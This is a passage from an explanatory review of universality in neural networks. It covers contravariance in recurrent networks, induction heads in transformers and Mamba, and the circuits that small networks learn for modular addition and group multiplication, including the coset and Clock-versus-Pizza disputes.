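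One possible explanation is that networks have to change more to solve a harder task. In lazy learning, a network mostly relies on the random features it started with, while in feature learning it reshapes them to suit the task. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, so networks with different starting weights can end up further apart.

They tested this idea by varying the strength of feature learning independently of the task. Like harder tasks, stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. But it made their behavior on longer trials less alike, whereas harder tasks had made it more alike. So harder tasks must also affect behavior in some way other than by strengthening feature learning.

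Networks with more similar dynamics can behave less alike because the dynamics were measured on training trials and the behavior on longer ones. For example, a network's memory might fade by 1% per step in a task that it fails if less than 75% remains. After 20 steps 82% remains, and the network performs as well as one with a perfect memory. After 40 steps only 67% remains, and it fails. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning fits networks too closely to the training task. In three of the four tasks, the average error on longer trials rose along with the variation between networks.

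### Larger networks and regularization

Making a network larger usually makes its learning lazier, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate in a way that keeps feature learning roughly constant. With this control, larger networks were more alike at all three levels. The trend also held without it, except that the largest networks trained on the three-bit memory task learned more lazily and their dynamics became less alike.

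Regularization favors simpler weights by adding a penalty during training. One version pushed many weights to zero, and another compressed the weight matrix into a few dominant patterns. Both made networks more alike at every level, perhaps because they removed features that weren't needed for the task.

The results for weights are harder to interpret than they appear in the table, because the distance depends on the size of the weights as well as their pattern. Both penalties shrink the weights, which brings two networks closer together even if their wiring is just as different. For networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues also divided the distance by the number of weights. Doubling the number of units quadruples the number of weights, but the distance between two random starting matrices at most about triples, so the score would fall as networks grew even without training.

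The measure also doesn't account for a symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a unit's activation, its bias and all its weights to and from other parts of the network doesn't change what the network computes. If two units excite each other with weights of 0.5, reversing one of them changes those weights to −0.5, and reordering the units doesn't remove the difference. Some of the measured disagreement in weights may therefore have no more effect on the computation than the order of the units does.

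### Does the principle hold?

Huang and colleagues conclude that their results support the contravariance principle. The evidence is strong for dynamics, where every method of making a task harder had the predicted effect. But agreement in the geometry of the activity, measured with SVCCA, did not change consistently, and the weights became less alike.

Cao and Yamins expected similarity only in functionally relevant respects, so the differences in weights don't refute their principle. But they show that the principle, like weak universality, is hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which differences are relevant.

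Cao and Yamins had suggested that a smaller network also limits the possible solutions, and that networks just large enough for the task would work best as models. Huang and colleagues instead found more agreement in larger networks. However, their smallest networks had 32 units, while three copies of the one-unit memory above are enough to remember three bits. Networks that barely fit the task might still behave as Cao and Yamins expected.

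Huang and Rajan recommend harder tasks, larger networks or regularization for finding shared mechanisms, and smaller or lazier networks for modeling differences between individuals. This advice is useful for designing experiments, but if a researcher adjusts the training until all the networks reach the same solution, that is weak evidence that an animal's brain uses it too.

### A mathematical version

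Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems, mainly for networks without recurrent connections. They measure a task's difficulty at each layer by $m$, the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity the network needs to solve it. If the activations of two networks match after a linear transformation, both in this layer and in the next, then under certain conditions at least a share $m/d$ of the layer's $d$ units match one to one. For example, if $m$ is 100 and the layer has 400 units, the theorem guarantees only that at least a quarter of them match.

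A second theorem explains why the layers would match. If two networks match at a late layer, they also match at the earlier ones, except for rare combinations of weights. The theorem requires minimal networks, in which no unit duplicates the work of others. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it is still unknown whether real networks and brains are close enough to minimal, and whether training tends to avoid the exceptions.

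They also say that their theory predicts the results of Huang and colleagues, because networks can perform the same computation with reordered, rescaled, redundant or unused units. Reordering doesn't fit the experiment, because the weight measure already corrects for it. Rescaling doesn't fit either, because it generally changes what a tanh unit computes. Redundant or unused units could still explain the results, but a network with many of them isn't minimal, so the second theorem wouldn't apply to it.

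## Induction heads as the best case for universality, 2021 to 2026

Many language models contain a circuit that continues repeated patterns, even though they learn from ordinary text rather than a narrow task that researchers designed. If a text includes "blue key" and "blue" appears again later, the circuit raises the probability of "key" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues described it in very small transformers in 2021. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters.

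### How the circuit works

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each word is one token. An attention head at token $i$ compares it with each token $j$ up to that point and computes a score:

$$s_{ij}=(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the contents of the residual stream at the two positions. The matrix $W_Q$ produces a query, which describes what would be relevant at token $i$, and $W_K$ produces a key, which describes what token $j$ has to offer. The score is high when they match. (The formula omits a constant that rescales the scores.) The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and writes a weighted mixture to the stream:

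$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O W_V\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j$$

So the query-key matrices determine where a head reads, and the output-value matrices determine what it copies from there. On the text "blue key ... blue", two heads in different layers work together:

1. At "key", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it. Its query-key matrices match every position with the preceding one, whatever the words are. Its output-value matrices copy the identity of "blue" into a separate part of the stream at "key", which now also holds the information "preceded by blue".
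2. At the second "blue", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the word "blue". Its key matrix reads the "preceded by" information at each earlier position instead of the word itself, so the query and key match at "key".
3. The induction head attends to "key". Its output-value matrices copy the identity of "key" into the stream at the second "blue", in a form that raises the model's output score for "key".

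If the score at "key" is 5 and the scores at the other nine positions are 0, the weight on "key" is $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 0.94, so nearly all of the head's output comes from "key".

A single ordinary head can't do this. At the second "blue" it could find the first "blue", but it would then copy "blue" instead of "key". The stream at "key" contains nothing about the preceding word until another head writes that information there. The circuit doesn't store which words belong together, so it works on pairs the model never encountered in training.

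When a word has had several continuations, an induction head can attend to all of them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced such a "statistical" induction head in a small transformer. If "blue" was followed by "key" three times and by "door" once, and the head attends equally to all four continuations, "key" receives 75% of the attention.

### The survey of 34 models

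Olsson and colleagues studied small transformers of one to six layers, with and without feed-forward layers, and larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They also built small models with a modified form of attention.

To find induction heads, researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, but a model can predict the second half by copying the first. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier appearance. To count as an induction head, a head needed a high prefix-matching score and also had to raise the output score of the token it attended to.

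Induction heads formed abruptly and early in every model with more than one layer, after one to three billion tokens of training in the small models and 2.5 to five billion in the larger ones. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 afterwards, in both small and large models. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token was typically about 1.5 times ($e^{0.4}$) as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

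To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues modified the models so that each key mixed the current token's key with the previous token's, which performs the function of the previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. In the small models, the researchers also ablated heads one at a time and found that induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in the attention-only models.

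"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had no ablations for the larger models and at most 15 snapshots from each of their training runs. But it found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the copying test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language during translation. Another worked on a list with four types of line, where, for example, a month and an animal got the label 0 and a color and a fruit got the label 3. About 65% of that head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type.

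Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed an alternative explanation for the large models. The abrupt change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would let induction heads and other useful circuits form together.

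The survey included only one training run of each model, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the examples in the same order. It therefore shows that induction heads recur across model sizes and designs, but it doesn't test the effect of the random seed. Later work examined that effect, for example by comparing previous-token heads across Pythia models trained with different seeds.

### Why the circuit might recur

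Copying is useful because text often repeats itself. In the training data used in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens, or nearly a third, completed a pair that had already appeared in the same stretch of text. Any language model that learns to exploit this repetition will reduce its loss considerably.

A transformer also has few ways to continue a repeated sequence. Memorizing common word pairs doesn't help with a new surname or an invented term, and a single ordinary head would copy the wrong word. In the two-layer attention-only model they understood best, Olsson and colleagues saw no real alternative to induction heads. Recurrent networks trained on the three-bit memory task may have turned out similar for the same reason.

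If models form induction heads because they need to copy, a model that can already copy should form fewer of them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying component. They formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

Still, models can produce the same behavior in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which adds each token's position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an early head at the second "blue" finds the first "blue" and copies its position, say 7. The induction head adds one and attends to position 8, where "key" is. The prefix-matching score can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because the head attends to "key" in both. A high score in many models therefore shows that the behavior recurs, but researchers have to trace the connections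 to find out whether the circuit does too.

The same mechanism can also form in different places in a network. An induction circuit needs an earlier and a later head, so a transformer with three layers and one head in each has room for exactly three competing induction circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained such a model. To find which circuit prevailed, it rebuilt the trained model with only one of the circuits at a time and checked which version had the lowest loss. This fits weak universality, with the family of possible circuits known in advance.

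### When induction heads form and when they don't

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads appear. One is the batch size $B$, the number of text passages the model processes before each update of its weights. The other is the context size $C$, the length of each passage in tokens. Induction heads begin to form after about

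$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens of training. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 46 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and 407 million for a batch size of 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800.

Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986 for models with 50 million to seven billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six combinations of settings with two more seeds, and the timing barely changed. This is good evidence that the seed has little influence on when induction heads form, though it doesn't show that they form in the same places.

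The formula may not hold for every training setup. Olsson and colleagues trained small models on about a million tokens per update, in passages of 8,192 tokens. For these settings, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 360 million tokens, but they formed after one to three billion. One possible reason is that the learning rate was rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads did not form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair. In further experiments, whether the heads formed depended mainly on how often pairs repeated and how reliably a word had the same continuation when it appeared again.

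Şahin and colleagues removed the incentive to copy without changing the text. They trained a one-billion-parameter model as usual but excluded from the loss any token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, without the abrupt change. After 5,000 updates, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens excluded reached 93.5%, so the missing incentive caused the drop, not the smaller number of tokens in the loss.

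These results limit the claim of universality, since architecture alone doesn't guarantee induction heads. The heads recur because most language models learn from long, repetitive passages and have to build their own method of copying.

### The same algorithm in Mamba

A harder test is to change the architecture and keep the training data. Mamba is a language model architecture without attention heads. Each layer updates a running state at every token, much like a recurrent network, and has a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to Pythia-160M, an openly available transformer. Both were trained on the same dataset and split text into tokens the same way.

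Wang and colleagues traced Mamba's induction circuit by changing one word in a repeated pair, such as "key" to "door", and recording the new activations. They then ran the model on the original text, inserted these activations along one path at a time, and measured how far the output score for "key" fell. The running state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. Information about the pair entered that state one token late. For example, in "blue key fits ... blue", the convolution combined "blue" and "key" at "fits".

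| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Combine "blue" with "key" | A previous-token head, at "key" | The convolution, at the token after "key" |
| Keep the pair available | The residual stream at "key" | The running state, which later tokens update |
| Retrieve "key" at the second "blue" | An induction head attends to "key" | The model reads "key" from the running state |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same algorithm. The match is convincing at that level, since each model links a word to the one before it and, when the earlier word reappears, uses it to look up the word that followed. But the models' components do not correspond one to one, and the researchers could not explain the one-token delay. They describe their circuit comparison as qualitative, and it covers one Mamba model.

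Their comparison of features is quantitative. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature in Pythia, they then found the most strongly correlated feature in another model:

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model, autoencoders trained with another seed | 0.81 |
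| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture as well as the seed lowers the average by only 0.02. The true drop is probably larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features for each match. The best matches were also mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, while more complex features tended to match less closely. Even so, single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures, so comparing only single components would miss much of the agreement.

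### One circuit, different roles

A circuit can recur in many models and still matter more in some than in others. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with induction scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in all eight small models it examined, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. But ablating the top induction head significantly reduced copying in only some of the models, and the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Because the test removed one head at a time, other induction heads may have also supported copying, so the results show that a single head's importance varies but don't establish that GPT-2 can do without the circuit.

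The larger dispute concerns in-context learning, a term with two meanings. Olsson and colleagues meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. Many other researchers mean the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a model given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" should answer "late". Literal copying can't produce "late", because the word isn't in the prompt.

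*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads that produce a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite". To test a head, researchers can average its output over many prompts for one task and insert the average while the model processes a prompt with scrambled answers. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. Some of these function-vector heads attend to earlier answers in a list of examples, as an induction head might, but don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

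Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating induction heads could also damage the function-vector mechanism.

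Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than one billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads reduced it substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Much of the disagreement thus arose because studies measured two different abilities and called both in-context learning.

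In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, while in larger models function-vector heads mattered more. Yin and Steinhardt see this as a challenge to strong universality. But induction scores were similar across model sizes, so the same circuit could still recur at every size even though what the heads contribute changes.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguished two kinds of induction head in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Token heads copy single tokens, while "concept" heads copy the meaning of whole words. A concept head attends to the last piece of a word that the model has split into several tokens. Ablating the token heads left the models unable to copy nonsense, but they could still paraphrase meaningful text. When Llama-3-8b had to repeat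 a Python loop, it wrote an equivalent one-line version. Ablating the concept heads instead made the models worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, so this division may not be the same in every model.

Feucht and colleagues also separated concept heads from function-vector heads by copying head outputs from one translation prompt to another in Llama-2-7b. Copying the concept heads' outputs changed which word the model translated, while copying the function-vector heads' outputs changed the language it translated into. On this account, function-vector heads specify the task and concept heads supply the content, and a model needs both to translate.

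Other tasks depend heavily on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with three billion parameters lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

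Induction heads might also matter as a stage in learning. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

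Results from the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without an incentive to copy count against a strong version of this idea. The model learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt about as early in training as the ordinary model did. When no example in the prompt had the correct answer, it averaged 22.1% over 34 tasks, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still developed. But the model kept some weak induction heads, so the experiment shows that the usual abrupt change is unnecessary, but not whether a model could learn these tasks without induction heads.

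The role of copying can also change within one training run. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) measured how much the heads that favored copying contributed to the output of the model OLMo-2-7B throughout its training. Their contribution peaked at 0.71 nats (the unit of the loss figures above) after nine billion tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. How important these heads appear therefore depends on when in training a researcher examines the model.

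## Small networks that learn arithmetic, 2023 to 2025

Researchers have found induction heads in many language models, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a transformer could copy, so it is hard to say how many other solutions the models could have learned. Arithmetic allows a sharper test of universality because mathematicians already know its structure. For some methods, this structure gives every feature a network could use, so researchers can write down the family of solutions before checking which ones the network trained from each random seed learned. They can also test a network on every possible input, since the tasks are small. Addition modulo 113, for example, has only 12,769 possible questions.

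### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. 5 + 9 modulo 12 is 2, just as nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer had learned to add modulo 113 with trigonometry. With 12 in place of 113, the method works like this:

1. The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $2\pi ka/12$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $k=1$, each step is 30 degrees, as on a clock face, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270.
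2. It adds the angles. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.
3. It gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/12)$, which is highest when the sum of the angles points at $c$.

The method also works with $k=5$, where each step is 150 degrees. This puts 5 at 30 degrees and 9 at 270. The two angles add up to 300 degrees, which is where 2 lies on this circle.

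| Candidate $c$ | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=5$ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

A network that uses only $k=1$ and one that uses only $k=5$ are both always right, but they have different features inside. The neighbors of 2 are 1 and 3 in the first network, and 7 and 9 in the second.

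Using both frequencies increases the correct answer's lead over the next best from 0.27, with $k=1$ alone, to 2. Some frequencies can help but can't solve the task alone. With $k=2$ alone, for example, 2 and 8 get the same score.

### From addition to groups

Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is a special case of one that works for any finite group. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into another element of the set. Combining any element with the identity element leaves it unchanged, and combining it with its inverse gives the identity. Bracketing a longer combination differently doesn't change the result. The numbers from 0 to 11 form a group under addition modulo 12. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called S5, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

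A representation assigns a square matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For addition modulo 12, a matrix that rotates the plane by 30 degrees can stand for 1, and one that rotates it by 60 degrees can stand for 2. A representation is irreducible if no choice of coordinates splits its matrices into smaller, independent blocks. Irreducible representations play the role that frequencies play in modular addition, and every finite group has a limited number of them.

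S5 has seven irreducible representations. One assigns the number 1 to every element, so it is useless for computing. The others are the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers, two representations with 4 × 4 matrices (called standard and standard-sign), two with 5 × 5 matrices and one with 6 × 6 matrices. For any finite group, the squares of the sizes of all its irreducible representations add up to the number of elements. S5 has 120 elements, and 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, so the list is complete.

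The general algorithm has three steps:

1. The network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ of the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them, which gives $\rho(ab)$, the matrix of the correct answer.
3. It multiplies this by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and takes the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

$$\text{score}(c)=\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

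If $c$ is correct, $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, whose matrix has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo $n$, the matrix is a rotation by $2\pi k(a+b-c)/n$, and its trace gives the cosine formula above.

In S5, the sign representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. It gives 1 to the 60 candidates that match the correct answer in this respect and −1 to the other 60, so it can't identify the answer by itself. The standard representation can, because its score is the number of objects that a candidate $c$ and the correct answer put in the same place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and a candidate with two objects exchanged scores 2.

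The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part for a network, because ReLU units add their inputs instead of multiplying them. For the sign representation, where $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1, four units are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)=2xy$$

### What each seed learned

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, including addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, S5, and S6 (the rearrangements of six objects). For each group they used two architectures, a plain network with one hidden layer and a one-layer transformer, with four seeds each, for a total of 56 networks. They also trained the plain network on S5 with 50 seeds.

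The researchers examined one S5 network in detail. It had learned the sign and standard representations, and the scores that these two predict explained 84.8% of the variation in its outputs. Ablating the part of the hidden activations that corresponded to the standard matrix of $ab$ raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 of random guessing. Ablating the sign part instead raised it to 0.0009. Ablating the parts that corresponded only to $a$ or only to $b$ didn't change the loss.

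The same kind of ablation had a large effect in every network of the survey. Without the representations it had learned, each of the 56 did worse than random guessing, even on the examples it was trained on. With only those representations, 54 of them kept a loss below 0.04. But which representations they had learned depended on the seed:

| Seed | Frequencies for addition modulo 113 (transformer) | Representations for S5 (plain network) |
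|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | sign, standard-sign, standard, one 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | sign, standard |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | sign, standard, the other 5 × 5 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | sign, standard |

Each entry lists the representations in the order the network learned them. The frequencies look random. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only one appears in two of the four transformers. If each transformer's frequencies were chosen at random, there would be 1.3 such repeats on average.

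The distribution in S5 is less even. Over the 50 seeds, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, standard-sign and the two 5 × 5 representations less often, and the 6 × 6 one never. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simple representations more often than complex ones, but found only a loose tendency. For example, networks learned standard more often than standard-sign, although the two have matrices of the same size and standard-sign performs better for a given total size of the weights.

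The order in which networks learned representations also varied. Networks trained on S5 usually learned the sign representation first, but one network trained on S6 started with a 5 × 5 representation and never learned the sign. Architecture affected the number of frequencies learned. For addition modulo 113, the plain networks learned 10 to 15 frequencies each, while the transformers learned three or four despite having more parameters.

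Chughtai and colleagues accept weak universality and reject strong universality. All the networks seemed to use the same algorithm, with features from one known list, but the random seed influenced which features a network used, how many, and when it learned them. The network they examined in detail showed only two of the six features useful for S5. They still think a periodic table of features may exist for real tasks, although researchers would have to study many networks to fill it in.

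The results for S5 are stronger evidence against strong universality than those for addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other without changing the rules of addition. All the frequencies therefore suit the task equally well, and the random initialization determines which ones a network learns, much as it determines the order of the units. But no relabeling of S5 turns 4 × 4 matrices into 5 × 5 ones, so two networks that learn these different representations have found solutions that differ by more than relabeling.

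### The coset dispute

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the setup of Chughtai and colleagues but arrived at a different explanation. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices.

Their account relies on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements in S5 that leave object 5 where it is. Its cosets are sets of equal size that together cover the whole group. In this example, one coset contains the rearrangements that leave object 5 in place, another contains those that move it to position 1, another those that move it to position 2, and so on.

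Suppose that a unit has to detect whether two rearrangements, one after the other, take object 5 to position 1. The first takes object 5 to some position $m$. The second takes whatever is in some position $m'$ to position 1. Object 5 therefore ends up in position 1 exactly when $m=m'$. The unit can check this by addition alone:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added if this is $m$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
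| Value added if this is $m'$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two values cancel only if the positions match. If $m$ is 4 and $m'$ is 2, the total is 4 and the unit is active. If $m$ is 2 and $m'$ is 4, the total is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the unit wrongly indicates a match. A second unit with all the signs reversed is active in these cases. With such detectors for every object and every position, a network can rule out all the wrong answers.

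S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to test every one on every unit. Stander and colleagues measured how much each unit's input varied within the cosets of each subgroup. For over 99% of the units, some subgroup reduced the variation, usually to almost nothing. When they removed the units whose variation no subgroup reduced, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept exactly the same accuracy. The other two fell to 98% and 99%.

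They also changed the networks in ways for which the coset account makes definite predictions:

| Change to the S5 networks | Prediction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | Matching positions no longer cancel | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | They still cancel | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | Each unit becomes an exact detector, without a partner | 100%, with a lower loss |

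The most informative result is the improvement from switching to the absolute value, because we would normally expect replacing a network's nonlinearity after training to damage it. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

They found no sign of stored matrices except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Yet Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the standard matrices from the hidden activations almost perfectly. Both observations can be correct. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix whose entry for object $i$ and position $j$ is 1 if the object goes to that position and 0 otherwise. The coset units detect exactly these 25 entries. The standard representation is the same matrix with a constant part removed, so a researcher who can read the cosets from the activations can also calculate the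 standard matrices.

The outputs can't settle the dispute either, because a network that counts the objects on which a candidate and the correct answer agree produces the standard score plus 1. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this relationship, which explains why the outputs had matched the matrix account so well.

The accounts differ over how single units get from the two inputs to the answer. On this question the coset account has better evidence, because it is more specific and passed tests that could have refuted it. In an appendix to the original study, Chughtai and colleagues had already noticed that the embeddings (the stored lists of numbers for each input) clustered by the cosets of a subgroup, and that the subgroup differed between runs, but they weren't sure this meant anything.

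Because each team found its own explanation in nearly every seed, the dispute is a case of non-identifiability rather than a difference between networks. It still affects the evidence for universality. Stander and colleagues describe units that detect the cosets of one ten-element subgroup. Depending on the run, these units fall under one 5 × 5 representation or the other. Under the matrix account these are two different circuits, but under the coset account they are one circuit with identical behavior. How much two seeds differ therefore depends partly on which explanation a researcher uses to compare them. Under both explanations, though, the networks learn circuits from a known family and vary in which ones they learn.

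In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed a unified account of networks that learn group operations. By then, researchers had also begun to disagree about which algorithm networks use for modular addition, a question that had seemed settled.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gave every position the same weight regardless of the inputs. Both placed the numbers on circles but seemed to use the circles differently.

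The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The Clock adds angles, which requires multiplying a number that depends on $a$ by a number that depends on $b$. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by weights that also depend on the input. The network with constant attention can't multiply in this way, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that it uses another method, which they call the Pizza.

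The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, where 5 + 9 equals 2, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270, so their midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway between the center and the edge. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the midpoint is on the edge at 30 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the center. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, which is like identifying a slice of pizza together with the slice opposite.

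Opposite numbers cause trouble. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the center of the circle, where all the lines cross, so the network can't tell the answers apart. The scores show this weakness. Apart from a constant factor, they are

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

The additional factor in the Pizza score is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.5 for 5 + 9 and 0 for 4 + 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite numbers, but some pairs are nearly opposite. Networks can compensate by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle for one frequency can be close together on the circle for another.

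Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that their two example networks differed:

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in $a$'s and $b$'s embeddings (1 = identically) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Share of the variation in correct-answer scores that remains when $a-b$ is fixed | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

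Reducing the networks to a single circle made the contrast sharper. The constant-attention network then failed completely for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. This weakness wasn't visible in the intact networks, much as differences between crabs aren't visible in their normal stomach rhythm.

Zhong and colleagues also report that networks switch abruptly between Clock and Pizza as their width or attention strength changes. Some networks run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others don't arrange the numbers in circles. If this is right, the solutions differ in more than their frequencies, and even weak universality needs a broader description than Chughtai and colleagues gave.

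### An approximate version of an old theorem

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed such a description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem about one modulus into problems about its factors. Since 12 = 3 × 4, a network can calculate 5 + 9 modulo 12 by finding the sum's remainders on division by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2, so the answer is 2.

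Two frequencies together can single out one number. With $k=4$, the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 share the highest score, and with $k=3$, the numbers 2, 6 and 10 do. These sets are cosets, and 2 is the only number in both.

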